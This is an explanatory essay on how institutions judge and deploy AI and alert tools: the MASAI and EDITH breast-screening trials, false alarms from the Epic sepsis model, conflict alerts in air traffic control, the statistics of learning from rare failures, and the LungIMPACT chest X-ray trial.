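Breast screening is a good place to look for a competency trap because it has a well-practiced method and a large trial of an alternative. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Neither knows what the other has concluded, according to *AIMS Norway*, from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health (FHI). Double reading gives high certainty but takes a lot of time, since nearly all the women are healthy. In Britain, fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer, according to Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

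The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested another way of dividing the work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports interim results of 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers found.

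*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, with the same rate of false alarms. Doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, which is 12% fewer per woman screened.

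That last difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The study was designed to show that AI reading was at most 20% worse on this measure, which it narrowly did. Lead author Jessie Gommers and colleagues note in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the study was not powered to show that AI was better.

The percentages also imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Many of the other 65 or so might have been found at a later screening, when they were larger. Some might never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them led to treatment she didn't need. Researchers can learn how many were of each kind only by following the women through more rounds of screening. The trial's leader,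 Kristina Lång, called for such studies, and for work on cost-effectiveness, in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*.

A competency trap arises only if the new method looks worse until people have practiced it. In MASAI, AI reading did better over the whole trial, even with the early months counted. Radiologists may have done worse at first, but any dip was too short or too small to erase the advantage across the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group. They were still reading mammograms, which they already knew how to do. A programme that copies MASAI has less reason to worry about early losses than the ward in the worked example.

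### How far screening programmes have changed

Sweden has moved fastest. Sjödin (2025) listed at least six regions that planned to introduce AI-supported mammography, including Skåne, Värmland and Halland. By March 2026 all Swedish regional cancer centers had allocated money for it, according to *Jämlik och effektiv cancervård med kortare väntetider* (2026), a report from Sveriges Kommuner och Regioner, the association of Swedish municipalities and regions. Lång told Lund University that many regions had already started and that the bar was "rather low", since they mainly had to connect the software to their existing IT systems. English hospitals found it much harder to connect AI software for chest X-rays to their systems.

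Norway is running its own randomized trial, AIMS, with a target of 140,000 women. It started in one region in November 2024 and in a second in September 2025, and had recruited about 57,000 women by December 2025, according to FHI (2025).

Britain has only just begun a trial, called EDITH, that will compare ordinary double reading with using AI either to replace the second reader or to decide how many people should read each image. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* had given an April start. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), listed May 2026 as the planned date for enrolling the first women. Zhang reported in late November 2026 that the trial had started in Cambridgeshire, the first of about 30 sites. It will enroll 660,000 to 700,000 women by the end of November 2028. Ireland's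 health service was still "exploring" the technology in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

Official advice also varies. As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest adding AI to double reading but advise against having a single radiologist read with AI. Both recommendations rest on very low-certainty evidence. Neither quite matches MASAI, where some mammograms had one reader and some had two. Ten Italian medical societies recommend that mixed approach, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. The European Society of Breast Imaging still treats AI as an optional aid and notes the lack of data on long-term outcomes (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026, in *ESR Essentials*).

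### Trap or sound caution?

Sunk costs and job fears don't explain much of the remaining delay. Double reading consists mostly of radiologists' time, which a programme has to pay for again each year. Radiologists are also scarce. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the EDITH trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The college represents the profession, so it has an interest in saying this, but layoffs are still unlikely during a shortage.

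Britain has good reasons to run its own trial. MASAI followed women for two years, but British women wait three years between screenings, which gives a missed cancer longer to grow. Sweden also invites women from the age of 40, while Britain mostly invites those between 50 and 70. EDITH will test several AI systems. University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes the AI as being as accurate as a human expert at finding cancer in a mammogram, but that doesn't show how radiologists will behave once they know the AI's assessment. Screening programmes widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided mammography, which then proved disappointing.

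Waiting also delays any benefit to patients. EDITH treats one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, a figure chosen to match MASAI. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, so a gain of that size would mean about 2,100 more cancers found at screening each year. The number of lives saved would be smaller, since some of those cancers would have been treatable later and others harmless.

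One way to tell caution from a competency trap is to ask whether a programme gains experience with the new method while it waits. Britain and Norway do. In Britain's EDITH trial, about two thirds of the women will have their mammograms read with AI, which will give radiologists at 30 sites several years of practice and show whether they improve. But the trial started at least six months after the date in its own registration, and caution doesn't explain that delay, because radiologists gained no experience with AI reading during it.

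The case for a trap is stronger where programmes add AI to double reading and change nothing else. In Germany, many radiologists already use AI in official screening without extra funding, under national rules that are more than 20 years old. Detection has improved, but Katalinic, a researcher who studied its use there, told AuntMinnieEurope that "it hardly changes the workload for radiologists", because two people still read every image. A short-staffed programme that uses AI this way gains little time to learn another method. It also gets no practice with single reading, so it can't produce the evidence that might get the European guidelines changed to allow it.

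Even a good trial can fail to change a programme if everyone returns to the old method when recruitment ends. Norwegian radiologists anticipated this, and in February 2026 an expert group discussed whether AI reading could continue after AIMS as an implementation study (FHI, 2026). British sites will face the same question at the end of 2028. EDITH's final analysis needs more than three years of follow-up, and if the sites switch the AI off while they wait, their radiologists will spend those years practicing double reading.

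## False alarms and rare failures: why experience teaches institutions little about a tool's worth

The MASAI researchers could tell whether AI reading of mammograms worked because they had 106,000 women, random assignment and two years of follow-up. A nurse judging a sepsis alarm usually has only the alerts from the last few shifts. Most of those alerts were probably false, and most would be false even if the alarm were good.

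### How many alarms are real

A tool's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that point to a real danger. It depends on the tool's sensitivity (the share of real dangers it flags) and its specificity (the share of safe cases it leaves alone), but also on how common the danger is.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. They identified sepsis separately, using public-health surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. Sepsis occurred in 2,552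 stays, about 7%. The model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis.

That gives a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. In 1,000 stays with 70 sepsis cases, the results would look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alarm | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alarms are real, or about 13% (the study's exact counts give 12%). A specificity of 83% sounds respectable, but the 17% error rate applies to 930 stays, while there are only 70 sepsis cases to find. In general:

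Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The share of alarms that are real depends on prevalence, which is the share of cases in which the danger is present. If a much better alarm has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 55% of its alarms are real when 7% of patients have the condition. That falls to 14% when 1% have it, and to under 2% when one in 1,000 has it. The software is identical in all three cases, so staff who watch for a rare danger will have a worse experience of a good tool than staff who watch for a common one.

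Even the real alarms in Michigan often came too late to help. The model flagged 843 stays with sepsis, but only 183 of them involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged stays to find one patient whose treatment the alarm could have sped up.

The Michigan researchers found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. AUC is a common measure of accuracy. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes. A billing code can show that a patient had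 sepsis without showing whether the alarm came before the doctor noticed.

### Later tests and a better version

Other hospitals' results were closer to Michigan's than to Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined data on 922,754 patients or hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.65 for the first version.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version outperformed the first at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

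| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Score that triggers the alarm | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

At the same sensitivity, 7% to 14% of the first version's alarms were real. The new version also held up when the researchers compared it with doctors' recognition of sepsis, which was the first version's great weakness. When it was right, its typical lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 hours at one site to 7.1 hours at another. But at least three in four of its alarms were still false at nearly every site.

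Even that figure depends on what one counts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version at three hospitals near Boston. They found 6 false alarms for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they counted each prediction separately and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second count is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift.

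Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it sounds, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and the mute then suppresses the later, correct alarm. The Boston hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, so others may get better results. Even so, a hospital that mutes alarms to spare its nurses should check which ones it loses.

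### TREWS and the patients whose alerts got a quick answer

TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, has better evidence of helping patients. A 2022 study of five hospitals by Roy Adams and colleagues found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly than among the rest, after adjusting for measured differences between patients. The uncertainty range was 1.7 to 5.1 points. The study included 6,877 patients who met the criteria for sepsis, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies death rates of roughly 14% with quick confirmation and 18% without.

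Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives an example of how the lack of random assignment could widen the gap in outcomes between patients whose alerts are answered promptly and those whose alerts wait. An alert may wait because the care team is small or overwhelmed, and such a team may also give fluids late and miss complications.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 14% of sepsis patients die on well-staffed wards and 18% on short-staffed ones, and that confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Well-staffed wards confirm 80% of alerts within three hours, and short-staffed ones confirm 30%. If both kinds of ward have the same number of patients, 15.1% of those with a quick confirmation die, compared with 17.1% of the rest, a two-point gap that the alert did nothing to cause. Adams and colleagues adjusted for as many such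 differences as their records allowed, so the bias in their study should be smaller, though unrecorded differences could remain. Bias can also make an alert look less useful than it is, since doctors may respond fastest to the patients who look most likely to die.

The study compared quick responses to TREWS alerts with slow ones. Both groups had TREWS, so the comparison can't show how many patients would have died without it. A doctor who had already recognized sepsis could confirm the alert at once, and the patient's survival would then count in favor of responding quickly, even though the doctor hadn't needed the alert.

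A randomized trial could settle much of this. To detect a fall in deaths from 17.6% to 14.3%, researchers would need about 1,900 sepsis patients in each group, which is fewer in total than Adams and colleagues studied. They would need more if they randomized whole wards instead of individual patients, or if staff ignored some of the alerts. Sepsis is common enough for hospitals to learn what an alarm is worth if someone sets up the comparison.

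### The hot stove effect

Without such a comparison, each user forms an opinion from experience. Continued use shows people when they have overrated an option, but they never find out that they underrated one they have stopped choosing, such as a tool a ward has turned down. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They argued that people and organizations can look averse to risk or change when they are only repeating what has worked and avoiding what hasn't.

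Suppose nurses stop opening an alarm's alerts if the first ten they open are all false. If 12% of the alerts are real, about 28% of the nurses will stop. The vendor then improves the alarm so that 25% are real, and only about 6% of new users would stop after their first ten. The nurses who gave up earlier don't notice the improvement, because they no longer open the alerts. A colleague who happened to see three real cases in the first ten keeps opening alerts and soon learns that the alarm isn't as good as it seemed.

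Most nurses don't give up on an alarm completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who choose a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. Reading fewer alerts slows learning. It takes about 60 alerts to distinguish an alarm that is right 25% of the time from one that is right 12% of the time, with the usual statistical safeguards. A nurse who gets ten alerts a week would need six weeks if they opened all of them, and more than ten months if they opened 13%, the share that staff at one large system acknowledged in 2023.

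At one hospital, a rule-based sepsis alert produced so many false alarms that clinicians stopped engaging with it. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes how the hospital then built a better model and deliberately set it to sound less often. The new model caught 76% of cases instead of the intended 80%. Contrary to the simplest version of the theory, the hospital did try again, but it accepted a few more missed cases because of the earlier alarm's reputation.

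The University of Michigan also resumed using its alarm after pausing it. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, it paused the Epic alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, when nurses reported too many of them. It was using the first version again by the time it introduced the second in November 2024. A hospital has managers and data analysts who can reconsider a tool after the nurses have made up their minds about it. Duke's arrangement should offer some protection too, because its rapid response nurses monitor the model as part of their job and so keep seeing its output whatever they think of it.

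Organizations can also overrate a tool for years. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first Epic model, nearly three years after the better one came out. Staff who use an alarm see its false alarms but not its misses, so continued use can leave its faults hidden, although Denrell and March's reasoning suggests that use should expose them. In Michigan, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases without giving nurses any sign of the misses, and researchers needed a study of 38,455 hospital stays to count them.

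### Air traffic controllers and the alerts they don't answer

Conflict alerts in air traffic control have a longer record. They use fixed rules instead of machine learning to warn a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close. The controller faces the same problem as the nurse.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It estimated that 81% to 87% were nuisance alerts, which were valid under the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information. Controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts in the airspace around airports or to 62% of those elsewhere. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) drew on these figures after the midair collision near Washington in January 2025, as its chair told Congress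 (Homendy, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

The evidence suggests that many controllers didn't respond because there was nothing left to do, so the 44% is not a reliable measure of distrust. When controllers did act on a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. More than a third of the terminal alerts were so brief that the controller must have already dealt with the problem, or it had resolved itself. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, such as a loss of the required distance between aircraft.

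Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people ignore true ones or respond to them late. They analyzed 495 alerts from en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, and classed 45% as false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding to them late. They concluded that the FAA didn't need to change its alert rules substantially, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues had urged it to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority.

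The disagreement matters because many people assume that false alarms always lead people to ignore alerts. Wickens and colleagues tested this more directly, but only in en route control. A controller can often see a conflict developing on radar and act early, so the alert serves as a backup, whereas a nurse with eight patients may have no other warning. False alerts can also be far more common than in either US study. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) found that 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months in one block of West African airspace were false, partly because the system misaligned position data from different sensors.

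Neither US study provides much evidence about alerts that come seconds before a collision. The 2007 sample included roughly 300 unanswered conflict alerts, none of which involved an operational error. With a sample that size, the true error rate among unanswered alerts could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. Controllers receive so many alerts that even a much lower rate could be disastrous.

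The design of the alert also makes it harder to learn from. Three algorithms check for conflicts, some using the aircraft's predicted paths and others their current positions. The controller gets the same alert from all three, so experience with the least useful kind affects the response to the most urgent. In 2007, Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended alerts with several levels of urgency, and the NTSB made much the same recommendation to the FAA in 2026.

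### When the failure hardly ever happens

A hospital has plenty of sepsis cases to learn from, but midair collisions are too rare for a regulator to learn much by counting them. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes organizations that learn from so few events by studying a single one in depth, collecting many people's accounts and interpretations of it, and by treating near-misses and imagined events as further experience. Accident investigators work this way. They can uncover a danger nobody had considered, but one accident can't show how often a given tool would prevent others.

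To measure how much a tool reduces failures, an institution has to count failures with and without it. Suppose the tool halves them, and the institution compares two periods of equal length. It wants at most a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting the halving (80% power). Each period must then be long enough for the institution to expect about 46 failures without the tool and 23 with it.

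Counts of rare, independent events vary by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected number. If a tool cuts expected failures from 46 in one period to 23 in another, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √(46 + 23), or about 8.3. The expected difference of 23 is about 2.8 times as large, which is the margin required for 5% significance (1.96 standard deviations) and 80% power (another 0.84). Detecting the effect of a tool that prevented only a fifth of failures would require about 350 expected failures without it and 280 with it.

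| Failures per institution without the tool | One institution, half the time with the tool | 100 similar institutions, half of them with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a year | 9 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 a year | 92 years | 11 months |
| 1 in 10 years | 920 years | 9 years |
| 1 in 100 years | 9,200 years | 92 years |

No single institution will see enough rare failures to prove such a tool's worth, and what it does see can mislead it. If an institution averages one fatal failure every ten years and buys a useless tool, it still has a 61% chance of having no fatal failures in the next five years, and its managers may well credit the tool. If another institution with the same failure rate buys a tool that halves the risk, it still has a 22% chance of at least one fatal failure in those five years. Its managers may then have to justify keeping the tool to a board of inquiry.

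### Other sources of evidence

Near-misses are much more common than accidents, so they can provide evidence sooner. Homendy cites an FAA study of two air traffic centers in which about 15% of threats, such as a crowded radio frequency, led to an error, and 13% of errors led to a situation with a reduced margin of safety. Only about 2% of threats led to such a situation, so an analyst who counts threats instead has about 50 times as many events to work with.

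An analyst who counts near-misses instead of accidents has to assume that a tool that halves the near-misses also halves the accidents. It may not, if the tool catches the simple conflicts that air traffic controllers would have resolved anyway and misses the confusing ones that kill people. If the count relies on voluntary reports, a new tool may also change how many people report. Near-misses can also be read in two ways. March, Sproull and Tamuz pointed out that a collision avoided at the last moment is evidence of danger and also evidence that the safeguards work. Staff who settle on the second reading may relax a little each time. Homendy describes this as the normalization of deviance, a term that came out of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and refers to people gradually accepting departures from the rules because nothing bad has followed.

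Pooling data from many sites shortens the wait further, as the last column of the table shows, but only if the sites are alike. For the first Epic model, the meta-analysis attributed 99.7% of the variation in results to real differences between sites. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. With the second version, applying Emory's trigger score of 37 to Michigan's patients would catch well under 60% of their sepsis cases, so an average over all four systems would not suit any of them particularly well.

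Sites that pool their records also have to define a case the same way, or they may be measuring different conditions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham health system. One definition produced 5,832 cases and another produced 2,366.

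Dutta and colleagues ran the second Epic model silently, so it scored live patients but staff saw nothing. Tuttle and colleagues' data also came from a silent period. A silent trial is probably the best test a hospital can run before switching an alarm on, because it uses the hospital's own patients and nobody has reacted to the alerts. Once staff can see the alerts, their responses can make the alarm look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and researchers use those same orders to decide whether the patient had sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, though sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new model went live.

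They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but their hospitals already depended on the alarm for patient care. A hospital therefore has its best chance to run a tool silently before it first adopts it. Silent running can't show whether staff will respond to an alert or whether patients will benefit. It also reveals failures that happen once in ten years no faster than ordinary experience does.

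In a simulation, researchers can stage as many failures as they want and vary one condition at a time to see how people respond. In a 1989 experiment that Homendy cites, people who had been working in a simulated air traffic control room for more than 90 minutes were slower to notice two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. But designers can include only the failures they have thought of, and they usually make danger much more common than it is in real life. If half of all simulated cases were dangerous, 94% of the alerts from the alarm described earlier, which has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would be real. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous at work, staff who had learned to trust the alarm in training would find that fewer than 2% of its alerts were real.

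## Tools in the wrong place: the wrong task, the wrong step, or only on paper

Safety-critical institutions seldom have good evidence of how valuable an oversight tool is, so they often choose where to use it for other reasons. Managers may put it where they can measure the savings, where it is easy to install, or where other institutions have put theirs, even though people may be coming to harm somewhere else. Institutions can misplace a tool in three ways: they apply it to the wrong task, use it at the wrong step, or adopt it only on paper.

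| Form | How it comes about | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong task | Managers pick the task where benefits are easiest to count or errors are least likely to end in court | If the tool worked perfectly, how much of the institution's worst harm would it prevent? |
| Wrong step | The tool improves one step of a process while the main delay or error lies in another | If this step took no time and had no errors, how much sooner would the patient get treatment? |
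| Only on paper | The institution benefits from having the tool or policy whether or not anyone uses it | What did staff last do differently because of it, and when? |

The first Epic sepsis model, with its late warnings, had a sensible task but came at the wrong step.

### What US hospitals use AI for

The best figures on which tasks hospitals use AI for come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, analyzes the answers for 2023 and 2024. It covers predictive AI, meaning software that gives each person a score or a category, such as the risk of sepsis or the chance of missing an appointment. The share of hospitals using it within their electronic records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Among those hospitals,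 use for billing and scheduling grew fastest, while the share using it to monitor health stayed at about a third.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the 2025 answers as shares of all hospitals, including those without AI. For a rough comparison, the third column of figures below shows the 2024 shares multiplied by 71%.

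| Use | 2023, hospitals with predictive AI | 2024, hospitals with predictive AI | 2024, all hospitals | 2025, all hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 92% | 92% | 65% | 70% |
| Finding high-risk outpatients | 78% | 87% | 62% | 59% |
| Scheduling | 51% | 67% | 48% | 53% |
| Billing | 36% | 61% | 43% | 53% |
| Recommending treatments | 43% | 45% | 32% | 41% |
| Monitoring health | 34% | 33% | 23% | 39% |

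Hospitals use AI for billing partly because a finance director can count the savings by comparing the claims that insurers rejected this month with last month's. Finding out whether an alarm prevented deaths, however, takes a large study. The most common use of AI in 2025, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors can notice on the first day that it saves them time.

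A billing tool often benefits the same budget that pays for it. But with a sepsis alarm, the IT department may pay a license fee and nurses may spend many hours on the extra work, while the savings from shorter stays go to other wards or to an insurer. The alarm may be well worth having for the hospital as a whole, but each department head can reasonably conclude that someone else should pay for it.

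Liability also gives hospital managers a reason to start with billing. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, points out that hospitals have lawyers and quality-improvement staff overseeing clinical care, and that the Food and Drug Administration has rules for clinical tools. Operational tools, such as those used for billing, have no comparable oversight, so they may appeal to a manager who wants a quick success with little legal risk.

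Hospitals also use the AI their records vendor supplies. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from their records vendor. Of the hospitals on the market leader's records system, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest. Hospitals with models from their records vendor were much more likely to use AI to recommend treatments (53%, compared with 16% of those relying only on other sources) and to monitor health (37%, compared with 17%).

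Vendors explain less of the growth in AI use for billing. Among hospitals that got their AI only from other sources, the share using it for billing rose from 13% to 73% in a year. These hospitals were a fifth of the total but accounted for about half of the overall rise. ONC attributes such increases partly to hospital chains adopting a tool in all their hospitals at once, so what look like hundreds of separate decisions may be far fewer.

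A tool's software can also be built for the wrong task. Nong told Tradeoffs about a well-known case from 2019, in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm meant to find very sick people who needed extra help with chronic illness. It predicted what patients would cost, because its designers had treated cost as a measure of illness. Black patients often cost less because they have less access to care, so they had to be much sicker than white patients before the algorithm recommended the same help. Cost was easy to count, and the algorithm could predict it well while doing badly at finding the patients who needed help.

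### Have hospitals put money before safety?

The survey doesn't show that they have. Hospitals had turned to inpatient risk first, and at 92% in 2023 that use had almost no room to grow. Use for billing rose 25 points from 36%, which closed 39% of the gap to universal use. Use for finding high-risk outpatients rose only 9 points, but that closed 41% of its gap.

"Monitoring health" is also narrower than it sounds. The survey gives wearable devices as its example, and a hospital with a sepsis alarm would report it under inpatient risk. The category rose more than any other in the table between 2024 and 2025. Some of that rise must come from a change in the survey, which in 2025 also counted tools outside the electronic record, where software for wearables may well run.

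A billing model isn't an oversight tool, but it becomes a safety problem if it takes engineers, money and managers' attention away from tools that monitor for danger. The survey has no data on whether this happens. The 92% also doesn't show that inpatients are well protected, because the survey counts a hospital that scores the risk of falls on one ward the same as one that monitors every bed for sepsis, whether or not anyone reads the scores.

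Most American hospitals first used models to make predictions about inpatients and only later used them for billing. Some people defend the opposite order, starting with administrative tasks, because mistakes there do less harm. A hospital can then learn to install, test and correct a model before a patient's life depends on the result. This is a good argument for a hospital that has no AI yet.

Errors in administrative tools can also affect patients' care. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes a scheduling tool that clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) examined. The software predicted which patients would miss an appointment, using details such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and booked a second patient into the same slot. If both turned up, each got less of the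 doctor's time. UCSF decided instead to offer patients who seemed likely to miss appointments flexible scheduling, telehealth visits and help with transportation or childcare. The same prediction could therefore reduce patients' time with a doctor or help them get to the hospital, depending on how staff used it.

Hospitals also seem to learn less about checking AI from these tasks than the defence assumes. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals using models for billing or outpatient follow-up were less likely to test them on their own data than hospitals using models to predict inpatient risk. Nong and her colleagues suspected "a misperception that administrative applications of AI are lower risk than clinical tools." A hospital that never tests its billing model gets very little practice in catching the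 model's errors.

### LungIMPACT: a faster report and the same wait

A tool can do the right task and still help little because the delay is at another step. The clearest evidence is LungIMPACT, a randomized trial of AI for chest X-rays at five English NHS trusts. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested between July 2023 and December 2024. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients.

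The AI, a product called qXR, read every X-ray immediately, and the radiologist or radiographer who wrote the report could see its markings. On randomly chosen days, it also sent an alert to the worklist for each X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report those first. Because the AI read the images on all days, the trial tested whether reordering the queue helps.

| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritization | With prioritization |
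|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan that the X-ray prompted | 7 days | 6 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant, not the difference in the stage at which doctors found the cancers. For all CT scans together, including many unrelated to the X-ray, the median was 53 days in both groups.

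Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If a step takes up a fraction f of the whole wait and a tool makes it s times as fast, the whole wait falls by:

f × (1 − 1/s)

Reporting took about 2 of the 46 days, so f is about 0.043. Going from 47 hours to 34 makes s about 1.4. The wait for a diagnosis should then fall by a little over 1%, or about half a day. Even an instant report would remove only 2 days. (Medians don't add up exactly as averages do, but the rough size is right.)

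Later steps can cancel out even that half-day gain. If a CT scanner is always busy and takes patients in order, putting everyone on its waiting list 13 hours earlier doesn't make any scan happen sooner. Patients just spend those hours waiting for the scanner instead of for the report. A patient can get an earlier scan only by moving ahead of someone else. If the next step is a weekly meeting of cancer specialists, about one patient in 13 would make an earlier meeting and gain a whole week, while the rest would gain nothing.

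The researchers planned the trial to detect a 10-day improvement in time to diagnosis, so it was too small to detect a half-day gain. Its results are compatible with a wait 17% shorter or 16% longer, roughly a week in either direction. They make a 10-day gain unlikely, and it would have taken a large gain to justify the cost.

### When a faster step does help

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had given them good reason to be hopeful. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes the radioX trial, in which radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 days for patients whose X-rays were reported after the patients had left. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the true effect could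 be much smaller or larger.

The formula above would not have predicted this, because it treats each wait as separate. A report that arrives while the patient is still in the building can remove several later waits (the letter, the phone call, the new appointment and the second journey), but one that arrives after 34 hours removes none of them. Cutting the reporting time from 47 hours to 34 may barely shorten the patient's overall wait, while cutting it to 20 minutes may shorten that wait by a month, provided a scanner is free.

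In the LungIMPACT trial, CT scanners apparently weren't available soon enough for prioritization to make a difference. England's recommended pathway for lung cancer calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, ideally the same day. Staff did 172 same-day scans, 88 with prioritization and 84 without, and 477 within 72 hours, again almost evenly split. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre that the bottleneck is "everything that happens next" after an X-ray is reported, not the reporting itself.

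The trial didn't require trusts to review flagged X-rays before the patient went home, so a supplier could object that it never gave prioritization a fair chance. Woznitza and colleagues argue that such a rule would have tested a new way of organizing care, which might work just as well without AI. Both positions have merit, but the trial tested what a trust gets if it buys the software and changes nothing else, and much of England's chest-imaging rollout, with its reordered queues, has been close to that. Woznitza and colleagues advise against using prioritization for these X-rays in its present form. For trusts that do want it, they suggest that each AI flag lead to an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a set of further tests.

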